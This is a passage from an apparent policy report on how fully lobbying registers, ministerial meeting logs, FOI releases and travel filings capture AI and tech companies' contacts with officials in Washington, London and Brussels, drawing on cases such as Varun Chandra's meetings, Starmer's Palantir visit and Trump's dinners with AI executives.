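James Thurber, who had studied lobbying for more than 30 years, estimated that about 100,000 people worked in lobbying and advocacy in Washington, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016). Public Citizen's percentages imply fewer than 14,000 registered lobbyists in 2025. Thurber's number is a guess, though, and covers a very broad group.

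At the other extreme, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Shadow Lobbyists Run Rampant in the Swamp* estimates that the unregistered workforce at large lobbying firms is only 3.8% of the number of registered lobbyists there. Lobbying is these firms' main business, so a high rate of registration is unsurprising. The study leaves out companies' in-house teams, which include an AI company's executives and policy staff. Its low figure and LaPira's high one could therefore both be right.

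### Matching British meetings to the register

Transparency International UK compared the British government's published 2020 data on meetings with ministers and senior officials against that year's official register of consultant lobbyists. At most 4% of the lobbyists in the meetings data were on the register.

Researchers have to download each department's files, put them into one format and give each attendee a separate row. The records share no identification numbers, so a computer looks for similar names, and someone then searches the register by hand for each consultant lobbyist. A company that appears under its trading name in one record and its legal name in the other is easy to miss. Transparency International UK calls the result inconclusive because of these difficulties.

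The 4% figure means that the register added very little to the departments' own lists of meetings. It doesn't mean that the other 96% of lobbying was secret, because everyone the figure covers was already in a published list. If a minister had dinner with an AI executive and the department didn't record it, the calculation would leave out the dinner.

The chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission wrote in October 2026 that the commission had heard that consultant lobbyists do 4–6% of all lobbying. Transparency International UK's 4% figure is their share of the lobbyists in meeting records, so the chair's figure doesn't confirm it. The two numbers also may not be independent, because Transparency International UK had given the commission its figure in April, and the chair doesn't say who supplied the 4–6% estimate or how they arrived at it.

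Both fit the law, which leaves in-house lobbyists off the British register. If an AI company uses only its own staff to talk to ministers, the register by design covers none of those contacts.

UK government departments used an average of 11 words to describe a meeting's purpose in the second half of 2025, down from 13 in 2024, according to Transparency International UK. The average in Scotland's lobbying register was 118. Word counts are a crude measure, as the group admits, but one of the most common descriptions in 2025 was "introductory meeting", which the Cabinet Office tells departments to avoid. The departments did publish on time in all four quarters.

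Transparency International UK also points out that journalists, not the register or the departments' disclosures, uncovered several recent scandals, including a former prime minister's lobbying for the finance company Greensill Capital.

### Counting a minister's meetings

The British records also show that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met people from or close to the technology sector 28 times between July and December 2024, according to The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025). That was nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each attended five of the meetings, and Meta attended four.

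Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between January and March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. Google and Anthropic had four each, Amazon and OpenAI two each, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia one each. Tech.eu counted only these seven companies, while the Guardian covered more of the sector, so the Guardian's 28 and Tech.eu's 15 do not form a trend. Beyond Kyle's own meetings, City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reports 161 recorded meetings between the technology industry and ministers or senior civil servants in the last six months of 2024, about six a week.

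Kyle defended the meetings as part of his job. He told a Google Cloud event, "Yes I've met tech companies", and said "that's how you deliver value for the public". A Labour source told the Guardian that he was "clearly working nearly 70% harder than his predecessors" and that he also met campaigners, academics and victims. His department made no apology for meeting an industry that employs nearly two million people.

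That is a fair reply to the count alone. A technology secretary needs to meet technology companies to do the job well, and five of the 28 meetings were about online disinformation during that summer's riots. Without those five, the increase over Donelan would be roughly 40%. The critics' better argument is about who else gets heard. UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, complained that a handful of global companies could influence policy directly while thousands of smaller ones could not. Testing that would require comparing Kyle's meetings with large companies to his meetings with everyone else.

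The tallies show that the disclosure rules worked for these meetings, because the public learned the companies' names, the dates and a brief description of the subject. But part of the increase over Donelan's tally may only reflect fuller record-keeping.

A count of the European Commission's meetings on AI would have a similar problem. Managers did not have to publish their meetings until January 2025, so the total for that year would probably be higher than for 2024 even if the number of meetings held stayed the same.

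### Interviews and news reports

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024, before most of the growth in AI companies' lobbying, so the interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of them, advocacy in 13, and academic capture (industry influence over researchers) in 10.

These figures show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it. An expert who mentioned private dinners may have attended several or only read about one.

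Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead. Of their 100 articles, 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared stories about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two members of the team read each article separately and labelled the kinds of corporate influence it described. They chose identical labels for 21 articles, agreed on at least one label for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they still couldn't agree on.

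The final count was 249 instances of influence, and 11 articles contained none. The most frequent types were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law, such as contested readings of copyright or privacy rules. One label, applied to at least six articles, covered private meetings outside the channels that lobbying transparency laws regulate. It is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring informal access.

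Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Neither percentage is a good measure of how common lobbying is, because the forum articles reflect researchers' concerns and the Reuters reports reflect what Reuters covered around the summits. The low initial agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply, even for the people who devised them. A reporter also has to learn of a private meeting before anyone can label it, so the best-hidden contacts are the least likely to be counted.

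### Why there is no coverage rate for AI companies

The studies of registers agree that many people who try to influence policy in both Washington and London are not registered, often because the law doesn't require them to be. GAO's high compliance figures are consistent with this, since registered lobbyists can fill in their forms correctly while just as many other people never have to file any.

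But the percentages can't be combined to estimate what share of AI companies' contacts with officials is on the public record. The Kyle tallies cover only some of the recorded contacts, those with one minister over a few months. Nobody outside the companies and governments could count all the contacts, recorded and unrecorded, and possibly nobody inside them has.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from two incomplete lists. Suppose a minister's published diary included 40 meetings with AI companies, the companies' published lists included 30, and 20 meetings were on both. The diary would have included two-thirds of the meetings on the companies' lists. If the lists were independent, the diary would also have included about two-thirds of all the meetings, so the total would be about 60.

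None of the general lobbying rules in the US, the EU or the UK makes AI companies publish a list of their meetings, so the number of unrecorded meetings can't be estimated by comparing companies' lists with officials' lists. Even with both lists, the estimate would probably be too low, because a dinner that both the executive and the minister prefer to keep private is likely to be missing from both.

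## Released documents compared with official logs

Even without lists of meetings from AI companies, a reporter can check individual contacts against the government's own documents. The reporter looks up an official and a company in the published log, then sends an FOI request for the calendar entries, emails, briefings and minutes. If the department releases any, the reporter can see whether the log includes the contact and how much of the conversation the entry covers.

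Comparing released documents with official logs can show that something is missing from a log, but it is a poor way to estimate how much. Requesters choose officials they already have reason to wonder about, and when a request is refused, they have no documents to compare with the log.

Comparing released documents with official logs requires both a log and a working FOI law, so most of the clear examples are British. US cabinet secretaries have no general duty to publish a diary, so EPIC had little to compare with the papers it got from the AI commission. The European Commission publishes its meetings, but the best-known European dispute was over Ursula von der Leyen's texts with Pfizer's chief executive, which the Commission's meeting rules don't cover.

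### Varun Chandra's 16 meetings

Varun Chandra joined Downing Street as Keir Starmer's business adviser shortly after the 2024 election. Between October 2024 and October 2025 he met executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta 16 times. The government published none of these meetings, because special advisers don't have to declare them. The Guardian revealed them in May 2026 in *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*.

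Civil servants had recorded the meetings, and the released papers, though redacted, show some of what the companies wanted to talk about:

- Executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres and "AI growth zones", where data centres get preferential planning approval.
- At least four meetings covered regulatory reform. Joel Kaplan, a vice-president of Meta, gave Chandra feedback on the "UK regulatory landscape".
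- Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair, discussed President Trump's priorities with Chandra at Davos. Chandra later briefed him on Trump's state visit to Britain.
- Chandra seems to have agreed to help Oracle's top UK executive, Siobhan Wilson, meet Starmer. He also prepared the ground for Starmer to meet Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Even perfectly completed ministers' returns would not show introductions like these. If Starmer went on to meet Jassy, his return should list the meeting but would omit the adviser's conversation that led to it.

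Early in 2025 Chandra also talked to three Apple executives about the government's "commitment to removing barriers for businesses". On the same day the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, ordered regulators to cut rules that hold back growth, as part of an overhaul that Chandra had reportedly inspired. Reeves's order was almost certainly in preparation before that conversation, so it is unlikely to have been a response to it.

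The Guardian needed four FOI requests over 12 months to get this information, and it had to name the companies. When it asked for all of Chandra's external meetings, the Cabinet Office refused, calling the request "vexatious" and saying an answer would take a "burdensome amount of resources". The 16 meetings therefore include only those with companies the Guardian named.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were not on the newspaper's list, but Geoghegan reports that OpenAI hosted at least one of the 47 meals and events that Chandra declared as hospitality. In August 2024, before the earliest of the 16 meetings, Chandra co-chaired a Downing Street meeting with the heads of major AI companies, according to openDemocracy's *No 10 advisor involved in AI policy has financial interests in AI*. He must have had more than 16 contacts with the industry, but outsiders can't tell how many more.

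Geoghegan describes special advisers as outside FOI law. The Guardian could still obtain these records because civil servants had made them and the Cabinet Office held them. If an adviser meets a company without an official present, there may be no record to request.

Chandra's financial interests are better documented than his meetings, but mostly because reporters read company filings. He came to government from the advisory firm Hakluyt. The lobbying registrar later cleared the firm in a case about a breakfast he had arranged there. The Guardian reported that accounts published in April 2026 showed he still owned more than 300,000 Hakluyt shares. Hakluyt had reportedly agreed to buy his shares back over time at a fixed rate, which openDemocracy describes as fairly standard for people entering government from such firms.

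Chandra also held a stake of unknown value in a $50 million Hakluyt fund that had invested in several AI companies, including Viz.AI, which had a contract with the National Health Service. A Downing Street source told openDemocracy that he had declared all his interests and that the government would publish them in due course. Hakluyt keeps its client list private, so the public can't check whether any of the six technology companies was paying the firm while Chandra, its former head, was meeting them.

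Downing Street told the Guardian that meeting businesses was a "core and entirely expected part" of the adviser's role, and that he had helped to secure a trade deal and record investment from American companies. That is a good reason for him to hold the meetings, but it doesn't justify keeping them off a log, since ministers also meet businesses as part of their job and have to publish those meetings.

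### The prime minister's visit to Palantir

On 27 February 2025, the day he met President Trump, Starmer also visited the Washington office of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments. Peter Mandelson, then the British ambassador, accompanied him. Starmer met Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its UK head, Louis Mosley, according to the Financial Times' *Starmer faces questions over visit to Palantir office alongside Mandelson* (2026).

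Starmer's transparency return for January to March 2025 does not list his visit to Palantir, although Palantir announced it on LinkedIn and a pool photographer took pictures that day, one of which illustrates Wilding's *The state of Palantir*. The government says the event was a visit and not a meeting.

The official guidance distinguishes visits from meetings. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Ministers*, reminded Parliament that departments generally leave visits out of their logs but should include official meetings that ministers hold during visits, at home or overseas. The Cabinet Office uses one such meeting, a discussion about space strategy and investment during a visit to the National Space Centre, as an example of a good entry. A tour can also count as a meeting if it includes a substantive question-and-answer session.

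The government has described the event in nearly the same words for over a year. The Cabinet Office (2025) wrote in a letter refusing an FOI request that Starmer listened to a short presentation about Palantir's work, toured the premises and met staff. When asked in Parliament whether anyone had taken minutes, Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds replied that the event "was not a formal meeting" and that the department therefore held none (*Palantir*, 2025).

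MPs and peers then tried to find out how officials had reached that classification:

- In January 2026 an MP asked why the visit was outside the scope of the prime minister's return. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Palantir*, referred the MP to his earlier answer, which had been about minutes.
- Another MP asked whether anyone had taken informal notes. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Lord Mandelson*, described the presentation, the tour and the introductions, and did not mention notes.
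- In March an MP asked what officials had advised about the classification. Thomas-Symonds supplied a link to the published guidance.
- In April a peer cited three paragraphs of that guidance and asked why the visit did not meet them. The reply, on Parallel Parliament, repeated the description and added a few lines about Palantir's defence contract.
- Later that month an MP asked whether Starmer had put any questions to Palantir after the presentation. The answer, also on Parallel Parliament, began with the same description.

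The guidance gives two factors for doubtful cases: government business and government resources. Both matter much more than whether the meeting was "formal". Whether Starmer asked questions matters because it comes close to this test. The embassy organised the visit, so it clearly used government resources. Nobody outside the room can say whether Starmer discussed government business, and without minutes there is little to check his recollection against.

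The Ministry of Defence described the event differently. In the written answer *Palantir*, Pollard (2026) called it "the meeting" and said that the defence attaché was present, along with about 11 uniformed personnel and civil servants who came to watch a technology demonstration. The word "meeting" doesn't settle how the guidance applies, but a demonstration for defence staff does sound like government business. The department already had a 2022 contract with Palantir.

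GB News' *Keir Starmer ‘broke ministerial code’ after meeting with top Peter Mandelson client* (2026) reports that Starmer's returns listed other visits from the same trip. If so, the omission of this one is harder to explain, though the listed visits may have included discussions that plainly counted as meetings. Downing Street sources told the channel that the unlisted visit was routine and that taking no minutes was standard practice.

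The case for logging it looks stronger than the case against, because the prime minister spent time with the head of a government supplier, heard a presentation about its work and had defence officials with him. But the guidance lets departments decide case by case, and listening to a presentation is not quite the active engagement it describes. The public knows who was there and when, but has only the government's summary of what they talked about.

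The government kept a better record of the next meeting between a minister and Palantir. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, met the company seven weeks after the Washington visit, and the Cabinet Office (2025) listed the date and the purpose, to discuss how AI could increase productivity. The public would probably have learned about as much from a similar entry for Starmer's visit, and the government would have avoided a year of questions.

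### Mandelson's stake in Global Counsel

The visit drew so much attention because of the ambassador's private interests. Mandelson had co-founded Global Counsel, a lobbying firm whose clients included Palantir, and he still owned part of it when he took up the post. According to the Financial Times, he had agreed to put his shares in a blind trust and sell them gradually. A blind trust is meant to keep owners from knowing what they own, which is difficult when the asset is a stake in their own firm. In February 2026, Global Counsel announced a deal for his 21% stake.

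Officials had advised before the ambassador's appointment that his role and interest in the lobbying firm would have to end, according to Byline Times' *‘My Personal Pride and Joy’* (2026). Even a complete ministerial meeting log would name Palantir but would not record this advice or show that the ambassador who came along part-owned the company's lobbying firm. Downing Street refused to tell the Financial Times whether Starmer knew that Palantir was a client.

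Global Counsel's own staff did not attend the visit, according to Pollard's *Global Counsel* (2026), so the firm probably had nothing from it to enter in the lobbying register. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence extended its agreement with Palantir without a competition. The Financial Times puts the new contract at £240 million over three years. Palantir told GB News that nobody discussed future contracts at the demonstration, and that talks about the renewal began before Mandelson became ambassador. The available records neither confirm nor contradict this account.

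### What requests and a parliamentary order produced

Requesters tried early on to get the papers behind the Palantir visit. The Cabinet Office told the campaign group Good Law Project that it was an "informal visit" without minutes. The Foreign Office had no record of any emails between Palantir and Mandelson's office, according to Good Law Project's *Mandelson's embassy fixed Starmer's visit to spytech firm* (2025). Since the embassy arranged the visit, somebody must have been in touch with the company, perhaps by phone or from another embassy address. A request limited to one office's emails would miss either kind of contact.

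Another requester, Donald Campbell, asked for any briefing Starmer had received beforehand and for correspondence between his office and Palantir over the following two and a half months. The Cabinet Office refused because the search would cost more than £600, the limit for central government, which it equates to three and a half days' work by one person. It mainly cited the correspondence, which it said would require searching the records of all Downing Street staff. A request for the briefing alone might have fallen within the limit, but the limit applied to the whole request. The Cabinet Office invited Campbell to narrow his request and warned that other exemptions might then apply.

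In February 2026 the House of Commons used a stronger power, a motion called a humble address, which requires the government to hand over papers. The motion covered Mandelson's appointment and his communications with ministers and officials. The Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026) calls the response the largest ever to such a motion. Every department had to search for papers, and ministers and senior officials had to check their personal phones as well as their work phones.

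The papers revealed approaches that no meeting log would contain. In July 2025 Mandelson emailed Starmer's two most senior aides to say that Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder, was in London, and asked, "would the PM like to meet him?" The email does not show that Starmer accepted. That August Mandelson wrote about the defence deal, "I am reluctant to intervene on Palantir." Byline Times, which reported both emails, also found a letter from Mandelson to Starmer about a technology partnership. Officials had blacked out the letter's entire contents.

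A third set of papers followed on 26 November 2026. It included a July 2025 letter in which Mandelson urged Starmer to press Trump for a technology deal during Trump's trip to Scotland (Cole, 2026, *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show*). No lobbying or meeting rule would have required the letter's publication because it was advice from one British official to another, even though Mandelson had a stake in a lobbying firm that worked for a technology company.

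According to the Cabinet Office, this search concentrated on messages sent directly between Mandelson and ministers or senior officials, and on minutes of meetings where they were the main participants. It excluded briefing material sent to wider distribution lists, and calendar invitations were not specifically requested. Mandelson declined to hand over information from his personal phone, and the government had no further way to search it. Officials could redact references to Palantir only with the agreement of Parliament's intelligence committee, on grounds of national security or international relations. That is a tighter check than an ordinary FOI request gets, but readers still can't see what the committee agreed to withhold.

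The motion also could not recover minutes that nobody had taken. On 10 February 2026 a defence minister told MPs at least four times that he did not know whether minutes of the Palantir visit existed. An MP complained in Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026) that the Cabinet Office had confirmed the previous October that there were none. Midlane (2026) points out in *UK Government Held Secret Meetings With Peter Mandelson’s Lobby Firm* that the Civil Service Code requires officials to "keep accurate official records", which they also failed to do for meetings with Global Counsel's clients.

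### Entries with very little in them

Many contacts already appear in official logs, but the logs don't show what people said. Ministers met executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times in the second half of 2024, according to Democracy for Sale's *“Shocking” scale of Big Tech’s influence over Labour*. Peter Kyle's meetings with AI companies as technology secretary are also logged. A logged purpose such as "to discuss AI and growth" would be accurate whether the company had asked for cheaper electricity, weaker copyright rules or nothing. Finding out what was discussed requires a request for each meeting's papers.

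Sometimes a request for details leads the department to change its account of what the meeting was.

Corderoy and Geoghegan found three examples involving former prime minister Tony Blair, whose institute promotes technology in public services and has received hundreds of millions of pounds from Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison. In June 2025 Blair met Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary. Her department logged the purpose as "stakeholder engagement". When the reporters asked what the two discussed, the department replied that the meeting was party-political and that it had no records. A month after the meeting, the department quoted Blair's institute in a press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons. The release doesn't show that they discussed the plan, but it makes "stakeholder engagement" an especially unhelpful description.

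The Foreign Office gave a similar answer about David Lammy, who met Blair the day before leaving the department in September 2025. Its log listed a "Meeting to discuss the Middle East", but the department told the reporters that this was a political conversation for which officials did not have to take minutes.

Lammy's successor, Yvette Cooper, met Blair in February 2026 to discuss Gaza, but the log left the meeting out. The reporters noticed a passing reference to it in a reply to an FOI request. The Foreign Office called the omission an administrative error and added the meeting to the log. Cooper's office said instead that she had met Blair in a personal capacity, with no civil servants present.

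It is very hard for an outsider to check whether a meeting was correctly labelled party-political. Meetings with that label don't have to be logged, and officials don't attend them or take notes, so there are no papers that could show the label was wrong. The Ministry of Justice told the information regulator that it had received "sufficient assurances" about Mahmood's meeting, then deleted the entry several days after the reporters asked for comment.

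Departments have reversed such deletions before. In 2020 Liz Truss's trade department removed her meetings with a think tank from its log, saying she had attended in a personal capacity, and restored them two weeks later after Labour objected. Researchers who compare logs with released papers need to keep dated copies of the logs because entries can disappear. Someone who first downloads the justice department's file today will not find Mahmood's meeting with Blair.

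## Cases of private dinners, lunches and sponsored trips

The White House currently publishes no visitor log, but President Trump himself posted the seating chart for his lunch on 29 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat on his right and Elon Musk on his left.

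### The lunch and the dinner before it

Isenstadt and Curi had already obtained the list of 31 acceptances. Counting Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, they identified 12 people from government and 19 from business. The officials included the vice president, the treasury and commerce secretaries and the director of national intelligence. The business guests included the heads of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and several chip makers, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At least three guests were investors, who may fall outside the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

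Trump told reporters afterwards that there was widespread agreement on "self-regulation". He also said the executives would try to reduce local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or working to lower energy costs. He and the company leaders signed voluntary safety standards, which Trump called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* says they released the agreement after the meal.

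The public record of this private lunch is unusually good, but it covers the result much better than the conversation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for leading companies to slow down, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI. The accord doesn't show whether they argued about this over lunch, or which company asked for which wording.

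Amodei had also dined alone with Trump on Sunday 27 September, two days before the lunch. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported the plan in advance in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources. One source said Trump had invited Amodei personally after a scheduling conflict kept him from a state dinner the previous week. Mion (2026) reported in *Trump hosting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for private White House dinner* that Trump then confirmed the dinner publicly. The Washington Post, quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*, noted that it was their first one-on-one meeting.

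The best evidence of what they discussed is what Trump said before the meal. He said he would raise the proposed slowdown and added, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win,'" according to Constantin (2026), in *Let's go and let's win*. Another obvious subject for Anthropic to bring up was the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, which a federal appeals court had upheld two days earlier. It is not known whether Amodei mentioned it.

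Constantin describes a brief that Amodei's opponents sent to the White House before the dinner to influence the president. It accused Amodei of "deep Democratic ties". Its origin is unclear. If a lobbyist sent it for a paying client, it may have been a lobbying contact under the LDA, but the client's quarterly report would not have to mention the document or its recipient.

Press accounts also disagree about basic facts. Barmann (2026), in *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch*, says the dinner was on Monday and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the lunch. According to the other reports, the dinner was on Sunday, and Isenstadt and Curi expected Altman to be at his company's conference in San Francisco. The other reports are more likely to be right, but an official log with names and dates would have settled both points.

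### What Anthropic's lobbying report can add

Both meals took place in the third quarter of 2026, for which lobbying reports were due on 20 October. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 20 July, uses the same form and shows how much these reports disclose.

The filing names seven lobbyists, and Amodei is not among them. Under the computer industry heading, it lists 25 specific issues, including export controls, more than a dozen bills and "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". Under the same heading, it reports that the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury.

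The form doesn't show which issues the lobbyists raised with which institutions. AI in health care appears in that long list, alongside the White House, and again under the health heading, alongside Congress alone. A reader can't be sure from this that the lobbyists discussed health care only with Congress. The form doesn't list the Defense Department, even though the company was in a dispute with it. Perhaps executives or lawyers handled the conversations with the department, or the LDA exempted them.

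If the third-quarter report followed the same pattern, a reader could compare it with the press coverage of the dinner like this:

| | Lobbying report | Press and Trump's statements |
|---|---|---|
| The dinner took place | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's representative | Lobbyists only | Amodei |
| Official | "White House Office", if a lobbyist contacted it | Trump |
| Date | July to September | 27 September |
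| Subject | Issues the lobbyists worked on | The slowdown, which Trump planned to raise |

Amodei's own name would appear only if lobbying took up at least a fifth of his working time. The White House entry would not reveal the dinner, because Anthropic had already listed the White House Office in July, before Amodei and Trump had ever met alone. The third-quarter report could be identical if neither meal had happened. It would also contain nothing about the lunch, where 18 of the 19 business guests did not work for Anthropic.

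The other US rules don't fill the gap. The rules on advisory committees don't cover a dinner for two, and they probably didn't cover the lunch, because its guests met once and signed promises about their own companies instead of giving the government collective advice. The public can't request the visitor logs for either day until 2034.

The public knows about the two meals because a source talked, Trump chose to publicise them and photographers were outside the West Wing, not because a law required disclosure. Trump could hold the next lunch without posting a seating chart, and the companies would have no duty to publish one either. The British government similarly left Keir Starmer's visit to Palantir out of its log, even though a photographer had recorded it.

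This kind of publicity also favours gatherings that the host wants people to see. A president has much more reason to publicise a gathering about a voluntary accord he is proud of than a dinner at which a company asks him to drop an investigation.

### Two dinners in 2025 and the Senate's closed forums

Part of the White House technology dinner on 4 September 2025 was televised. Trump hosted Zuckerberg, Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai, Apple's Tim Cook and other executives, and asked several of them on camera about their US investments. Zuckerberg gave a figure of at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone later picked up him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted.

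The more revealing exchange was about the government's antitrust suit against Google. Two days earlier, a judge had declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. Trump congratulated Google, and Pichai thanked the administration for its "constructive dialogue". His remark suggests there had been earlier conversations, though it doesn't show who held them or whether they affected the government's position. Viewers learned of the dialogue only because Pichai mentioned it on camera, and no rule required a record of the rest of the dinner after the cameras left.

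The public knows much less about a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in early April 2025. NPR reported that Huang attended the dinner, where a seat cost $1 million, and that the administration then shelved a plan to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export limits. NPR relied on unnamed sources, one of whom linked the decision to Huang's promise of new investment in American data centres.

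Later events make it difficult to conclude that the dinner changed the policy. Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it on 9 April, the day NPR published its story, that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July, after Huang had met Trump again, the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered another explanation, linking that decision to a trade deal with China over magnets.

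The dinner might have delayed the restriction by a few days, or it might have had no effect. Anyone who knew only about the dinner and NPR's story would have thought the lobbying had worked, but a week later it would have seemed to have failed. The order of events can't show whether the dinner influenced officials. Minutes might have helped, but they would show only what Huang asked for, not why officials acted.

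No general rule required anyone to publish the guest list. If the dinner raised money for a political committee, campaign finance law would require the committee to report its larger donors, with dates and amounts. Those reports would cover guests who paid, but not guests who attended for free or what any guest said to the president. The clearest official document in the episode was Nvidia's disclosure of the lost sales to its shareholders, which securities law required.

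In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed AI Insight Forums. The first brought Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and other executives together with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer released the names of participants, and many of them published written statements, but reporters could not attend. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the biggest companies were advising Congress out of public view.

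The forums were therefore quite open about who met whom and when, which was the organisers' choice. FACA doesn't cover Congress, and a chief executive below the lobbying threshold had nothing to report. An ordinary committee hearing would also have provided a transcript or a recording.

### Congressional aides in Austin

Travel is an exception to this lack of disclosure, because Congress requires its members and staff to report privately funded trips. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies.

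Many companies would pay for three days with the guests, who included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the majority whip, Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

Under House rules, an aide needs the Ethics Committee's approval before accepting a sponsored trip. The sponsor submits an agenda and a form with the trip's purpose, the House staff invited and the reasons for choosing them. Within 15 days of returning, the aide files a report with the cost of transport, lodging and meals. The Clerk of the House puts the papers online. Senate aides file under similar rules but have 30 days to do so.

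These filings disclose more about this contact than LDA reports do. Suppose an aide flies to Austin, has dinner with a chip maker and visits a data centre the next day. The public should be able to see the aide's name, the sponsor, the dates, the cost and the planned programme. The agenda may also identify the companies and speakers. The filings won't show whether the chip maker asked for a particular clause over dinner, but a researcher could use them to identify the dinner and ask about it.

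House rules also restrict who can pay for trips. An organisation that employs lobbyists can generally sponsor only a one-day event, while other private sponsors can pay for up to four days within the country. The ITI Institute's parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that lobbies Congress. The limit may explain why the institute sponsored the trip rather than the council. If so, the rule stopped the council from paying directly, but the aides and the companies still had contact.

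The publicity may not have come from the filings alone. Shaw published his story on 10 June, ten days after the aides returned and five days before their filings were due. Some aides may have filed early, but a reporter could also have started from a photograph of the group that the institute had posted on social media. The duty to file would have made the trip public even without the photograph.

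Four days after the aides came back, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to have safety audits twice a year and would stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the draft, while a policy counsel at Public Citizen said it would strip states of the power to respond to harms.

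Nobody is likely to have written most of the 269-page draft in four days, although the timing looks bad. The industry had also been campaigning for a federal standard for years. The trip could still have affected late changes or how the aides handled the bill afterwards. Disclosure rules can do no more than let critics ask about such effects, as these filings do.

The same executives could avoid the travel rules by flying to Washington and holding the same briefings near the Capitol. Gift rules might limit their spending on dinner, but there would be no sponsored trip to report, and the agenda and list of invited aides would stay private.

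### Dinners in the British returns

In October 2024 a senior official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a similar trip at public expense, flying out for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue" with Google at a cost of more than £6,000. The department listed the trip in its transparency returns, according to uktech.news' *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services*.

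The rule worked because the official was senior enough to have to file and the department had to account for the expense. If Google had paid for the dinner, the dinner should have appeared as hospitality. "Strategic dialogue" is a poor description because it could cover anything from buying cloud services to changing copyright law.

Other entries in the same returns were somewhat more informative. Officials met Anthropic in December to discuss its work on AI agents and their "potential in public services". They met Google at least eight times that quarter, more than any other company. One of those meetings was for a "chat on AI opportunities and technology in government". These entries show that the companies were discussing government use of AI, but not whether they were trying to sell anything.

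UK government records show that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dined with OpenAI's Sam Altman in March and April 2025. The Guardian later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two men had discussed giving everyone in Britain access to the paid version of ChatGPT, at a possible cost of £2 billion. People close to the talks said Kyle never took the idea very seriously. The government records did not reveal the proposal.

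### Dinner debates in Brussels

The European Internet Forum has hosted a more organised version of the private dinner in Brussels. Members of the European Parliament founded it in 2000 to discuss digital policy with companies, which pay to belong. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been among its members. Its events have included breakfasts and dinner debates, where politicians, Commission officials and companies can discuss a law still under negotiation.

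If the forum invites a Commissioner to a dinner debate on the AI Act, the dinner seems to fit the Commission's definition of a meeting, because the organisers planned it to discuss EU policy and a debate about a law isn't purely social. The Commissioner should therefore publish an entry and minutes. It is less clear whether the entry should name only the forum or every company at the dinner.

Trump's dinner with Amodei would be an easier case. A Commissioner who invited an AI executive to dinner and told reporters beforehand that they would discuss a slowdown could hardly call it a private social occasion.

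A member of the European Parliament who arranges to talk to Google over dinner should publish it as a scheduled meeting. But if the member attends a debate for 50 people and happens to sit next to Google's lobbyist, they could reasonably treat that as an event and publish nothing.

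## Cases of unpaid and part-time advisers

In July 2025 Jensen Huang went to the Oval Office to ask President Trump to let Nvidia sell its chips to China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also argued for this at the meeting, and Trump agreed before it ended, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*. Sacks was a special government employee (SGE). He was unpaid by the government and was still a partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm he co-founded, which owned stakes in hundreds of technology companies.

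### Two waivers for David Sacks

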